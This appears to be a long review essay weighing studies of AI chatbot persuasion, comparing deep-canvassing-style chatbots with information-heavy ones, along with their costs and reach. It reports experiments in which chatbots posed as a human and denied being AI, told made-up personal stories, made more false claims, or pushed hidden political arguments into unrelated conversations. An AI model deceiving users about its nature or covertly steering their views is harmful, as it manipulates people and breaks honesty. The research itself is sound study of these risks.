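The same experiment tested whether a chatbot persuades people better when it claims to be human. About half of the people assigned to a chatbot talked to one that said it was an AI assistant. The others talked to the same model, but it was instructed to pose as "Nicole", a 34-year-old primary school teacher from El Paso, and never admit to being an AI.

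The chatbot had about the same effect whether or not it posed as a teacher. The estimated difference was 0.00 points, with a margin of error of about 0.06, so posing as a teacher could have added at most around a sixth of the chatbot's total effect. The two versions were still indistinguishable five weeks later.

This is good news for anyone who hopes to use AI canvassers honestly, since a campaign would gain little by lying about what its chatbot is. It also counts against the idea that people change their minds because another person took the trouble to listen to them. If that were essential, Nicole should have done better. However, the experiment varied only what the chatbot claimed to be, and some participants may have guessed that Nicole was a machine. If most of them did, both groups knew they were talking to an AI, and comparing them reveals little about whether a human listener matters.

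The result doesn't favour deep canvassing over its rivals either. A good reason to charge a student lower fees is equally good from a teacher or a computer, so someone who thinks it is information that persuades people would have predicted the same tie.

### Transgender rights and the people who left

Crabtree and colleagues built their chatbot on GPT-4o and tested it in November 2024. Participants first filled in a questionnaire about five moral concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. The team gave the chatbot their answers and instructed it to argue for transgender rights in matching terms. With someone who valued authority it might cite medical associations, and with someone who valued loyalty it might describe families who stood by a transgender child. The team also instructed it to follow a sequence of steps modelled on deep canvassing: ask for the person's views, affirm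 the values behind them, find common ground or offer a simulated personal story, reframe the issue, and suggest something the person could do. A conversation took about six exchanges.

Of the 2,877 people in the trial, about half had this conversation and the rest went directly to the final questions. The conversation group rated transgender people 3.9 to 5.2 points more warmly on the 100-point feeling thermometer, depending on the statistical adjustment. The Miami canvassers raised ratings by about 10 points on the same kind of scale. The chatbot's effect was about 0.1 standard deviations on attitudes towards transgender rights and 0.23 to 0.28 on willingness to act, for example by signing a petition.

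Crabtree and colleagues left out a placebo conversation because an organisation deciding whether to deploy a chatbot wants to know how it compares with doing nothing. That is a sensible question, but the design makes the answer hard to interpret. People who had just discussed transgender rights at length could tell what the researchers were interested in much more easily than people in the other group. This is especially a problem for the result on willingness to act. In one sample conversation, the chatbot asks whether the participant might contact lawmakers or join an advocacy group, and the participant says yes. The survey then asks how likely the participant is to take similar steps, and answering "unlikely" would contradict what they had just told the chatbot.

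Dropout is a bigger problem. In the chatbot group, 12.2% of people left before answering the final questions, compared with 1.5% of those who had no conversation.

The people who left may have been colder towards transgender people to begin with, which would exaggerate the effect. The estimate for warmth falls from 5.2 points to 4.1 once the researchers take account of how people felt at the start. To find out how bad the problem could be, they also calculated worst-case bounds. The method starts from the fact that the group without a conversation kept more of its members. It assumes that those surplus members correspond to the people the chatbot drove away, and that they were the least supportive in their group. Removing them raises that group's average and shrinks the gap:

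| Outcome | Estimates with various adjustments | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth (100-point scale) | 3.9 to 5.2 points | −2.0 points |
| Attitudes | 0.09 to 0.13 SD | −0.14 SD |
| Willingness to act | 0.23 to 0.28 SD | 0.07 SD |
| Combined index | 0.22 to 0.29 SD | −0.05 SD |

Only the effect on willingness to act stays above zero. The worst case is unlikely, because it requires the chatbot to have driven away precisely the people who would have given the most negative answers. The researchers also knew how warmly everyone felt beforehand and could adjust for it. The conversation probably had an immediate effect close to the lower of the adjusted estimates, but most of it had faded a week later.

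Canvassing trials largely avoid this difficulty because they send the survey separately, days later, and include people who didn't finish the conversation. By Kalla's account, about a quarter of the people who open the door don't finish. Crabtree and colleagues put the chatbot inside the survey, so anyone who quit the conversation was likely to be missing from the data too. Researchers could fix this by sending the final questions in a separate survey to everyone who began.

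Offer-Westort and colleagues met the same problem when they tried to reproduce the Miami trial over social media. Their system is the most literal version of canvassing as a script. It detects which topic a person has raised and sends a message that the researchers wrote beforehand, adapted from the original canvassers' scripts. The messages give information or describe other people's experiences, and they encourage the reader to imagine being in a transgender person's position. Because the messages are prewritten, the system can't invent a fact or claim a childhood it never had, but it also can't respond to a detail that nobody anticipated. If a woman writes that her nephew has stopped coming to family dinners since he came out, the system may recognise the topic of family and send a relevant story, but it can't ask about the dinners.

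The trial's estimated effects were positive and statistically significant after adjusting for participants' characteristics and for who dropped out. Bounds based on weaker assumptions about the people who dropped out include zero, so the trial is compatible with either a useful effect or no effect. On its own, it adds little to the case for AI canvassing.

A canvassing-style chatbot had mixed results in a trial on transgender rights with little dropout. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* reports the trial as part of its second experiment, run in March 2025 with 5,267 people and a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. One of the experiment's three issues was whether transgender people should be able to use the toilets that match the gender they live as. The chatbot raised support by 6 percentage points, but a 60-second campaign advertisement raised it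 by almost 10, a difference that chance would not easily explain. Deep canvassing became known for its work on transgender rights, so a chatbot that had captured what made the Miami conversations work should have raised support at least as much as the advertisement did.

### How much of the method the chatbots used

Giving an AI a training manual for deep canvassing does not guarantee that it will follow the method. The published instructions and sample conversations depart from the method in several ways, some of which the researchers asked for.

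Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scripted greeting gives the chatbot's opinion on in-state tuition before asking for the participant's: "I think so, what about you?" Its instructions then supply rebuttals to three common objections. In a sample conversation from the experiment, a participant says that public money should go first to citizens and legal residents. The chatbot calls this a fair point and asks what makes the participant feel that the students haven't contributed. A canvasser following the method would have waited for an answer, but the chatbot adds in the same message that many of the students' families pay local taxes. The participant responds by defending the original position, as Kalla and Broockman's theory predicts, and the chatbot replies with another argument.

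The conversations were also short. The typical participant typed about 100 words and the chatbot about 260. Spoken at an ordinary pace, the exchange would last less than two and a half minutes, whereas a completed doorstep conversation takes about 11 minutes. In the second experiment, the survey automatically moved people on after 500 seconds (just over eight minutes).

Crabtree and colleagues' chatbot also departed from the method by repeatedly praising the participant for agreeing. It had instructions to avoid arguments and generally did so in the sample conversation, but at the end it called the person's willingness to support the policies "truly commendable". Such praise is judgmental because someone who hears approval for one answer can infer what the listener would think of the other.

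The model didn't reliably follow the tailoring instructions either. The researchers had a second AI label the transcripts, and by its labels about nine in ten conversations relied most on fairness, whatever the participant cared about. The chatbot used both of the participant's two main moral concerns in 36% of conversations and neither in 16%. People in better-matched conversations warmed more towards transgender people. But the researchers didn't randomize the matching, so the better-matched people may simply have been easier to persuade.

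Costello and colleagues' AI conversations seem to have come closest to deep canvassing on the doorstep. The AI asked participants about their own experience of immigration and told a story about a particular immigrant, and such exchanges were the best predictor of who changed their mind.

A newer study suggests that the canvassing instructions may have had little effect. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, asked people the same question about in-state tuition but used four later models. In some conversations, each model was told only to persuade the participant, with no advice on how. This plain instruction raised support by 21 percentage points, compared with 20 for the canvassing-style instructions in the 2025 experiment. When the models argued against a higher minimum wage, the effect was 13.3 points with the plain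 instruction and 12.5 with the canvassing-style instructions.

If the canvassing instructions had contributed much to the effect, leaving them out should have reduced it. But the later models may have compensated for their absence, and the participants were different people. A human advertisement on immigration also had a smaller effect in the later study, so that audience may have been harder to persuade. Only an experiment that randomly assigns people to the same model under one set of instructions or the other can separate the effect of the method from that of the model.

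### A chatbot that argues the conservative side

Human deep canvassers have campaigned almost entirely for liberal causes, and most of the AI trials also used liberal causes. Costello and colleagues argued for immigrants, and both Crabtree and colleagues and Offer-Westort and colleagues argued for transgender people. The exception is the minimum wage arm of the second experiment in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*. Kalla's team deliberately chose a conservative position for that arm, and the chatbot tried to persuade people that the federal minimum wage should not rise from $7.25 to $15 an hour.

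It succeeded about as well as on the other issues. Opposition to the increase rose by 12.5 percentage points relative to an unrelated video, compared with 9.7 points for a 30-second advertisement, a difference that could be due to chance. The instructions included the same advice about listening and compassion as before, along with an official projection that the increase would cost 1.4 million jobs and several ready-made stories, such as one about a baker named Maria who would have to lay off two of her seven employees.

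So a canvassing-style conversation can move people towards a conservative position on an economic question, although participants were still asked to extend sympathy, in this case to Maria and her staff. No AI trial has tested whether the method can persuade people to withdraw sympathy from a group, for example by reducing support for immigrants. Crabtree and colleagues also consider it an open question whether a chatbot could reduce prejudice against groups that conservatives belong to.

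The size of the effect may depend on which political side the model argues for. In November 2025, Chen and colleagues had four models argue against each participant's view on immigration or the minimum wage. The models shifted opinion by 17 to 26 percentage points when they argued for the liberal side and by 8 to 12 when they argued for the conservative one. These models had no canvassing instructions. The two sets of figures also come from different people, because only those who opposed a policy heard the case for it. The conservatives who take online surveys may be unusually open to persuasion, or the models may be better at making liberal arguments, and the experiment can't show which explanation is right.

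### The missing comparison with a trained canvasser

No published trial appears to have randomly assigned people to either an AI or a trained human deep canvasser on the same issue. The claim that an AI can match one therefore relies on comparisons between separate studies, with different participants, questions and delays, or on a video used in place of a person.

The closest experiment is by Hackenburg and colleagues, who recruited 19 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm. The typical canvasser had held about 10,000 conversations on the job. They received £140 an hour, had a week to prepare, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Members of the public gave their views on a policy before and after a text chat with either a canvasser or an AI, without being told which. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers moved people 6.9 points on a 100-point scale, and the AI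 moved them 5.9 points further than the canvassers did.

The AI clearly outperformed the canvassers, but the comparison didn't test it against deep canvassing. These canvassers normally raise money for charities, and the researchers don't describe them as deep canvassers. They also had to type, and couldn't paste in anything they had prepared. The AI had instructions to persuade with information, and it did better without attempting the canvassers' method. That makes it harder to argue that an AI should imitate canvassing.

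In two earlier experiments by the same team, members of the public and elite debaters did the persuading and then reported how they had done it. In 71% of the conversations, they said they had relied more on stories, the other person's values, or open questions and reflective listening than on facts. Those conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-based ones, and the AI outperformed them by 6.0 points. However, the persuaders chose their own approach, and asking a few open questions in a text chat is not necessarily equivalent to what the volunteers in Miami did.

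A fair comparison of human and AI canvassers would need a medium that suits both. Typing puts a canvasser who is used to talking at a disadvantage, and a chatbot can't knock on a door. The telephone is a reasonable compromise, because human deep canvassers are only slightly less effective by phone and an AI with a synthetic voice could follow the same training materials.

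## The view that AI changes minds by giving information, not by listening

The AI that outperformed the British fundraisers had instructions to inform people, not to get them to talk about themselves. Some researchers think that is why it did better. They accept that conversations with AI change minds and that part of the change lasts, but they think the AI does this by supplying many relevant claims, faster than any person could. This is nearly the opposite of deep canvassing. If these researchers are right, developers who train a chatbot to listen are giving up its main advantage.

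### Arguing with people who believe in conspiracy theories

The view draws heavily on research into conspiracy theories. Many psychologists thought that these beliefs satisfy psychological needs, so counterevidence should do little to change them. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) tested whether earlier counterevidence had instead failed because it was too weak and too general.

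According to MIT Sloan's account, participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo then summarised the belief and argued against it, responding to what that person had written. Suppose a man thinks the moon landings were staged because the flag seems to wave. A leaflet might list how many engineers worked on the programme, which doesn't address his reason. The AI can explain that a rod along the top held the flag out, and that the flag swung because the astronauts were twisting the pole.

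After three rounds of this, belief in the chosen theory had fallen by about 20% compared with a group who chatted about something else, and the effect was still there two months later. *Science*, which published the study, later issued an expression of concern. In *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, Phelan explains that the team had applied its screening rules for participants inconsistently. In September 2026 Costello, Pennycook and Rand released corrected data, with 2,044 believers in the main analyses. The estimate is still about 20%, so the finding appears to hold despite the mistake.

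*Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, a later experiment with a harder comparison, recruited 789 US adults in the days after the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024. Some people discussed their theory with an AI, while the comparison group either read a fact sheet about the shooting or chatted with an AI about an unrelated topic. Those who discussed their theory ended up believing it 0.38 SD less than the comparison group did. Facts seem to work better when they address a person's own reasons, although talking to something that replies may also help.

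### Removing the facts, or the rapport

The debunking chatbot was also friendly, so its manner might have helped change people's minds. Rand told Nieman Lab that his team tested this by instructing the AI to present the facts without building rapport. This version worked just as well, and he concluded that "the politeness isn't key".

*Just the facts* varied more of the conversation. Its 1,297 participants each had one of eight versions of a conversation with GPT-4. The AI still reduced belief when participants knew that it was trying to change their minds, when they were told to debate it, when it kept its explanations short, and when it offered facts without otherwise trying to persuade. The only version that had no effect was the one in which the AI tried to persuade people without presenting any counterevidence.

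That is good evidence that the facts mattered, but weaker evidence that nothing else did, because each of the eight versions had only about 160 people. The margin of error on a comparison between two versions is therefore roughly 0.2 standard deviations before adjusting for earlier answers, so the experiment could have missed a useful effect of a friendly manner.

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (*Nature*, 2025), Lin and colleagues tested 12 models across three elections, and in one version they forbade the AI to use facts and evidence. They concluded that facts were important to its persuasiveness. Chen and colleagues object that the ban may have made the AI worse at conversation generally. For example, a voter who asks what a candidate's tax plan would cost and gets a reply about hope and leadership may lose patience with the chatbot, whether or not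 facts would have persuaded them.

Generalising from the conspiracy experiments poses a similar problem. Someone who believes the moon landings were staged is making a factual claim, and it is hard to see how anyone could talk him out of it without mentioning evidence. Rand himself told The Wall Street Journal that "conspiracy theories are particularly vulnerable to evidence." Coldness towards immigrants may also rest on false beliefs, but a person can know the relevant statistics and still feel it.

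Asking questions, as well as giving counterevidence, may weaken even belief in conspiracy theories. *Using an AI-powered "street epistemologist" chatbot and reflection tasks* describes a chatbot that asked believers to reflect on the uncertainties in their own theories, and they were less convinced afterwards. So *Just the facts* shows only that an AI needs evidence when its task is to argue.

### Eight sets of instructions

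The largest comparison of listening with informing is in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. Kobi Hackenburg, who also led the study of the fundraisers, and his team had 76,977 UK adults each chat with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues, such as tuition fees or cutting carbon emissions to zero by 2050. Participants rated a policy on three 100-point scales before and after the chat, and the team averaged the three ratings. For each chat, the team randomly assigned the model one of eight sets of instructions, including a basic prompt containing only the instruction to be as persuasive as it could.

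The results in the table come from the supplement to *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. The table compares each set of instructions with the basic prompt, in points on the 100-point scale. The last two columns cover only the third study, which used the most capable models.

| Instructions | Effect compared with basic prompt, all studies | Effect compared with basic prompt, third study | Factual claims per chat, third study |
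|---|---|---|---|
| Information | +2.29 | +2.81 | 21.8 |
| Any mixture of strategies | +1.37 | +1.87 | 12.4 |
| Debate | +1.26 | +1.16 | 12.8 |
| What other people think | +0.04 | −0.91 | 12.0 |
| Basic prompt | 0 | 0 | 4.3 |
| Storytelling | −0.02 | −0.80 | 6.9 |
| Appeal to the person's morals | −0.78 | −1.82 | 2.1 |
| Deep canvassing | −1.53 | −3.47 | 2.4 |

Deep canvassing came last, 3.8 points behind information, but it still persuaded people. The basic prompt moved opinion by 8.3 points compared with no persuasive conversation, so the deep canvassing prompt must have moved it by nearly 7. The result is therefore consistent with the trials in which canvassing-style chatbots worked, but it suggests that the same models would have done better with different instructions.

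It is uncertain how much better the basic prompt worked than the deep canvassing prompt. In two of the four sets of conversations across the three studies, the deep canvassing prompt trailed by only about 0.7 points, which could be due to chance. The gap was widest in the third study, perhaps because the newest models could provide the most information, so withholding it reduced their persuasive effect the most.

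### More claims, and more false ones

The team attributes the persuasion to information density, the number of fact-checkable claims the AI makes in a conversation. They had GPT-4o count the claims, and its counts agreed well with those of two professional fact-checkers on a sample of messages. Across the eight sets of instructions, each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

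In the third study, the information prompt produced about 19 more claims per chat than the deep canvassing prompt. At 0.3 points per claim, the expected gap between the two prompts is 5.8 points, close to the actual gap of 6.3.

This view fits the rest of the table less well. Models that told people what others think made 12 claims per chat, almost as many as the debaters, but were less persuasive than models with the basic prompt, which made four. Telling people that most of their neighbours support a policy apparently does little to persuade them, even when the model gives a percentage. The team also randomised the instructions, not the number of claims. An AI told to lead with evidence may sound more confident or stick more closely to the point, and either could make it more persuasive.

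It is also unclear how much the claims need to fit the person. The conspiracy research suggests that fit matters a lot. Yet when Hackenburg's team gave models information about the participant, including the reasons that person had written down before the chat, persuasion rose by only 0.43 points on average. This may be because people state their main objection early in any conversation, so a model without the notes soon has it too.

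Persuading with more claims also meant persuading with more false ones. The team used a second AI with web search to rate every claim, and it judged 81% of them accurate overall. The share fell when models had instructions to inform:

| Model (third study) | Claims per chat, other prompts | Accurate | Claims per chat, information prompt | Accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 2.9 | 90% | 10.9 | 84% |
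| GPT-4.5 | 8.3 | 82% | 22.3 | 72% |
| GPT-4o (March 2025) | 9.4 | 78% | 27.8 | 62% |
| Grok-3 | 13.0 | 73% | 35.3 | 45% |

The false claims don't seem to be what persuades people. In a separate test, the team told a Llama model it could make up evidence, and it became slightly less accurate but no more persuasive. Models probably run out of solid evidence on a narrow policy question and then keep making claims without it.

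Participants were poor at noticing false claims. In the later study of debaters and fundraisers, Hackenburg and colleagues asked people whether their partner had lied or made things up, and the answers had almost no relation to the share of claims that were wrong. AI persuasion can also do harm, since it can lead people to adopt conspiracy theories as well as to drop them.

### Champion debaters, and an AI held to human speed

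If the amount of information is what changes minds, competitive debaters should be the strongest human opponents for an AI. Hackenburg and colleagues recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters helped choose the topics, and each was paid for about eight hours of research. They also competed for prizes of up to £1,000. In text chats with members of the public, they moved opinion by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale compared with a neutral chat. The AI, using the information prompt, moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

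Forty-three of the debaters then returned for coaching. Over two four-hour sessions they practised against the AI, read its instructions, and looked at what it would have written at any point in their past conversations. Afterwards they made about 50% more claims per chat. Their effect rose by about one point, which could be chance, and the AI's effect was still 4.1 points larger.

The researchers also made the AI match the debaters' pace and length. It normally replied in under a second with about 294 words, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. With these limits, the AI's estimated lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points, with a margin of error of about 1.7.

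The AI's advantage therefore came from something that long, fast replies make possible, and the most obvious explanation is information. The limits on length and speed cut the AI's claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across the human and AI groups in the first two studies, the number of claims predicted persuasion very closely, and after adjusting for it, the researchers could no longer detect an advantage for the AI.

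But a longer reply can also do other things, such as acknowledge more of what the other person wrote. The slowed AI scored about 12 points lower for the strength of its arguments and for how much people felt they had learned, and about 7 points lower for making them feel understood. The drop in feeling understood was smaller, which favours the information view, but there should have been no such drop if the handicap affected only information.

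The researchers are also unsure why making more claims is more persuasive. Each claim may add a little. A longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that a particular person finds convincing. Or people may treat the length of the list as a sign that the case is strong, without weighing the claims themselves. If the second explanation is right, listening and informing are less opposed than they seem, because a patient questioner could find the one convincing argument without reciting the other 36.

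### Raising money

Hackenburg and colleagues also tested whether the AI could get people to give away money, since people can change their answers in a survey without giving anything up. They worked with AppcoUK, a firm whose canvassers had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. After a text chat with either one of 18 AppcoUK canvassers or Claude Opus 4.6, participants could give away any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with people who had a neutral chat, those who talked to a canvasser gave about 7p more and those who talked to the AI gave about 21p more.

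The AI outperformed the canvassers by a factor of three, even though they were working for a charity they knew well. But these canvassers, like those in the test on political opinions, were fundraisers, not deep canvassers.

The result is also weak evidence about why the AI did better. The AI was instructed to explain what a donation achieves, but no version with different instructions was tested, so the effect of those instructions is unknown. Participants rated the AI above the canvassers on every possible mechanism the researchers asked about. Its largest lead was in helping people form a plan to give, rather than in supplying information. Participants also found the AI more empathetic.

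Information may matter less for actions than for opinions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that AI conversations increased signatures on real petitions by more than 10 percentage points. But the versions of the AI that changed attitudes most were not the ones that got the most people to act, so a campaign that wants signatures can't choose a chatbot by opinion surveys alone.

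### Newer models and the same instructions

Chen and colleagues gave later models the information prompt from Hackenburg's team, word for word, and compared it with a plain instruction to persuade. Overall, the information prompt gave no advantage. The averages concealed large differences between models in their second experiment:

| Model | Plain instruction | Information prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
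| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 |
| Grok 4 | 10.4 | 13.7 |

The figures are shifts in percentage points towards the position the AI argued for. The gains for Claude and Grok are small compared with the uncertainty around them. GPT-5 lost almost half its effect with the information prompt, and GPT-4.1, an earlier OpenAI model, had also done worse with it in the first experiment. The prompt therefore did not reliably make these models more persuasive.

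Defenders of the information view could answer that a modern model informs people anyway. In this experiment the typical chatbot wrote 757 words, and extra statistics may add little to a message of that length. Participants changed their minds no more in conversations with more sources and numbers than in others. They changed their minds less in conversations where the AI rebutted them, as a deep canvasser would expect, but stubborn participants also give an AI more to rebut. The AI's use of sources, numbers and rebuttals was not randomized, so the transcripts can't show whether any of these affected how much people changed their minds.

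These results weaken the claim that more facts always help. They aren't evidence that listening changes minds, because the plain instruction didn't include listening. The typical participant typed 68 words in these chats.

### What a deep canvasser could reply

A canvasser could reasonably object that none of these experiments tested deep canvassing. The deep canvassing prompt in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* is only about 150 words long and leaves out the exchange of personal stories. Storytelling was a separate set of instructions, so the experiment tested the two parts of the method on different people.

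The prompt also competed with another instruction, which told every model in the experiment, whatever its strategy, to say hello "and then start persuading". Canvassers are trained not to begin a conversation that way.

Hackenburg's team used GPT-4o to check whether the models followed their assigned strategies. It rated 1,000 of the conversations and judged that the models mostly followed their instructions. No human checked those ratings, and the standard was the 150-word prompt. A conversation could therefore be rated as deep canvassing without resembling the doorstep conversations in Miami.

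The chatbots in Kalla's experiments had much fuller instructions than the deep canvassing prompt, but they did no better than later models that were simply told to persuade. This comparison is loose, but it gives no sign that longer instructions would have made the deep canvassing prompt more effective.

The chats in the eight-strategy experiment also left little time for listening. They lasted nine minutes and seven turns on average, and participants could leave after two turns. Nine minutes is close to the 11 that a doorstep conversation takes, but people type more slowly than they speak. If a chatbot spends four of its seven turns asking a woman about her experience of the health service, it has three left for everything else, and she may have written only a few dozen words for it to work with. Short chats matter much less for the information prompt, because the AI can present most of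 its case before she types a reply.

That may be a fair test of chatbots as people actually use them, but it is a poor way to find out whether listening can change a mind when there is time for it. A human canvasser can't recite 37 claims in a visit, so listening may be her best method even if an AI has a faster one.

The canvasser's best reply is that the 707 issues differ from the subject deep canvassing is known for, which is prejudice. Most of the issues were policies on which a voter may know little, such as defence spending or zero-hours contracts, and a new fact can reasonably change such an opinion. In Miami, deep canvassing's effect on how people felt about transgender people appeared sooner and more clearly than its effect on support for the ordinance.

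Facts can sometimes reduce prejudice too. Rabb, Levontin and colleagues recruited 1,224 US adults who believed an antisemitic conspiracy theory and had some of them discuss it with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, instructed to debunk it. *AI dialogues reduce belief in antisemitic conspiracy theories and antisemitism* reports that these participants came to believe the theory less, and that those who had started out unfavourable towards Jews became more favourable. This supports the information view even on prejudice, which the canvassers also set out to reduce. But these participants' prejudice was tied to a specific false story that an AI could rebut, whereas a voter who simply feels uneasy around a transgender neighbour has made no claim for it to check. Factual correction also did poorly in a trial on attitudes towards refugees.

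## The view that little of this happens outside paid studies

Almost everyone in these trials talked to an AI because researchers had recruited them, and some researchers doubt that many people would otherwise start a conversation with a chatbot built to persuade them. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) calls persuasiveness the "easy" part and getting someone's attention the difficult one. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg's team similarly qualifies its own results, noting that it is unclear how many people would keep up a demanding political discussion with an AI outside a survey.

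### Reaching people and persuading them

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* follows the political scientist John Zaller in dividing persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and then accepting it. The total effect is the share of people who receive the message multiplied by the average effect on those who do. If a chatbot raises support by 20 percentage points among people who talk to it, but only one person in 100 does, support in the whole group rises by 0.2 points. An advertisement that everyone sees would have a larger total effect if it raised support by half a point.

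How hard it is to reach people depends on who is trying to persuade them. A campaign has to get strangers to start a chat. A company that runs a popular chatbot already has users, but most of them come for help with something else, so the chatbot needs an opportunity to bring up a political subject.

### Eight weeks of arguments in passing

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what such a company could achieve. They built a chatbot platform with most of the features of a commercial one and emailed invitations to 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, of whom 4,423 enrolled. For four weeks the team paid participants to use the chatbot for tasks such as planning trips, so that they would get to know and trust it.

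The team then randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. For 1,422 of them, the chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against the person's own view of universal basic income (UBI), a regular, unconditional cash payment to everyone. It could do this only when the conversation already touched on something like jobs or taxes, at most once per conversation, and in one or two sentences. The other 1,738 people used an unmodified chatbot. After eight weeks, 632 of these 1,738 had one overt conversation, in which a chatbot directly challenged their view of UBI. Everyone else had a placebo conversation about autumn.

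Velez and colleagues chose UBI to give the chatbot a good chance. Few Americans have firm views on it, politicians of both parties have endorsed similar ideas, and it is relevant to everyday worries about work and money. They also paid participants $4 for each week with at least ten conversations. Yet after five weeks, only a third of the stealth group had encountered the subject. The team then gave all three groups an economic news story and suggestions for economic topics. By the end, still only 60% of the stealth group had been in any conversation that mentioned UBI.

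| | Eight weeks of stealth arguments | One overt conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on a three-question UBI index | 0.034 SD (0.00 to 0.07) | 0.36 SD (0.31 to 0.41) |
| Shift on a payment of $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 percentage points (16.9 to 24.9) |
| Typical number of words about UBI | 54 per conversation that raised it | 212 |

The brackets give 95% confidence intervals, so the one-point shift could easily be due to chance, and even the effect on the index is barely distinguishable from zero. Seven weekly surveys during the experiment found no detectable effect from the arguments and no clear growth over time.

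The arguments' limited reach explains the smaller part of the gap between the stealth and overt effects. Assignment to the stealth group raised the share of people who received the assigned argument at least once by 51 percentage points. Dividing the overall effect of 0.034 SD by 0.51 gives an effect of about 0.07 SD on the people the argument reached. Reaching everyone would therefore have roughly doubled the overall effect, which would still be only a fifth of the effect of the overt conversation. Participants in the top third for openings in their earlier chats received more than twice as many of these arguments as those in the bottom third, but they were no more persuaded.

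A sentence or two in a conversation about something else is evidently a weak form of persuasion. The timing of the surveys also favoured the overt conversation, because its participants answered straight afterwards, while someone in the stealth group might have last read about UBI weeks earlier. Among people whose conversations gave the AI an opening to bring up UBI within 24 hours of the final survey, the estimated effect on those reached was 0.14 SD, about two-fifths of the overt effect of 0.36 SD. That comparison isn't randomised, but it suggests that the stealth effect faded over time, which would explain some of the difference. The team dropped a planned four-week follow-up survey because the stealth effect was so small, so we don't know how much of the overt effect would have lasted.

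The models that ran the platform, DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, were capable of larger effects. In a separate experiment, they shifted opinion on UBI by 0.56 and 0.82 SD in single conversations about it. During the four introductory weeks, the team also paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which had instructions to present it favourably to some of them. Those participants' opinion of social media improved by 0.17 SD, and part of the effect remained three weeks later. Hidden instructions can therefore shift opinion when people are already discussing the subject.

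A company could tell its chatbot to raise politics more often or argue harder, but users might object. Even with these restrained instructions, the stealth group rated the platform as slightly more biased than the group with the unmodified chatbot did, and rated their willingness to keep using it 0.14 points lower on a five-point scale. Participants didn't send noticeably fewer messages, but they were being paid to chat, and paying customers might have been quicker to leave.

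### How often people raise politics themselves

A chatbot has an easier task if the user brings up the subject, but users rarely do. On the experimental platform, 0.04% of conversations concerned abortion, 0.3% concerned immigration, and about 0.7% concerned the 2026 midterm elections, which were only weeks away when the experiment ended. Velez and colleagues also cite Anthropic's figures for US conversations with Claude in late September 2026. About 0.5% were about elections or voting, although nearly 6% touched on politics, policy or social issues.

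These are small shares of a very large number of conversations. McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, reports that millions of Americans turn to AI for election information. About half of US adults told the Pew Research Center that they use chatbots, and about 42% of those users said they search for information with them. A voter who asks a chatbot to compare two candidates gives it the opening that the stealth assistant had to wait for. Velez and colleagues think such voters are probably among the most politically engaged, and therefore among the hardest to persuade, but their experiment wasn't designed to test that.

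### The cost of persuading one voter

A campaign that doesn't own a chatbot has to pay to start each conversation. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* estimates the price by combining the results of its persuasion trials with the cost of finding people to talk. Kalla's team ran advertisements on Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, inviting people to chat, and similar ones offering $1 for a conversation. They also priced conversations on Prolific, a website where people take surveys for money.

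With the unpaid invitation, the team spent $199.74 on advertisements and got 55 conversations, or $3.63 each. Running the model added about five cents per conversation, for a total of $3.68. In the trial on college fees, an effect of about five percentage points remained a month later, so about 20 conversations would produce one lasting supporter, at a cost of about $74.

For comparison, the team estimated the cost of persuading someone with a YouTube advertisement that viewers can't skip. Political practitioners put the price at $50 per 1,000 views, or five cents a view. In the trial, the video had also produced an effect of about five points a month later, but participants had to watch it. The team therefore asked 12 experts how much of the effect would survive in real life. The median answer was 14%, and the lowest was 1%. The team used the lowest, which reduces the effect to 0.05 points,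 or one new supporter per 2,000 views. At five cents a view, each new supporter would cost $100.

| Method | Cost per conversation or view | Assumed lasting effect | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, unpaid Meta invitation | $3.68 | 5 points | $74 |
| Chatbot, Meta invitation with $1 payment | $2.64 | 5 points | $53 |
| Chatbot, Prolific | $2.39 | 5 points | $48 |
| YouTube advertisement | $0.05 | 0.05 points | $100 |

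The chatbot's apparent advantage depends on the assumptions in the third column. The team kept only 1% of the advertisement's effect but all of the chatbot's. With the experts' median of 14%, the advertisement would cost about $7 per persuaded voter, far less than the chatbot. If the chatbot also kept only 14% of its effect, its cost would rise to between $341 and $526. It may keep more than that, since someone who chooses to type to a chatbot is paying more attention than someone waiting for a video to start. But assuming it keeps the full effect is too generous, because the transcripts showed that people from Prolific were more persuadable or more willing to engage than people from Meta, and a single typed message was enough to count as a conversation.

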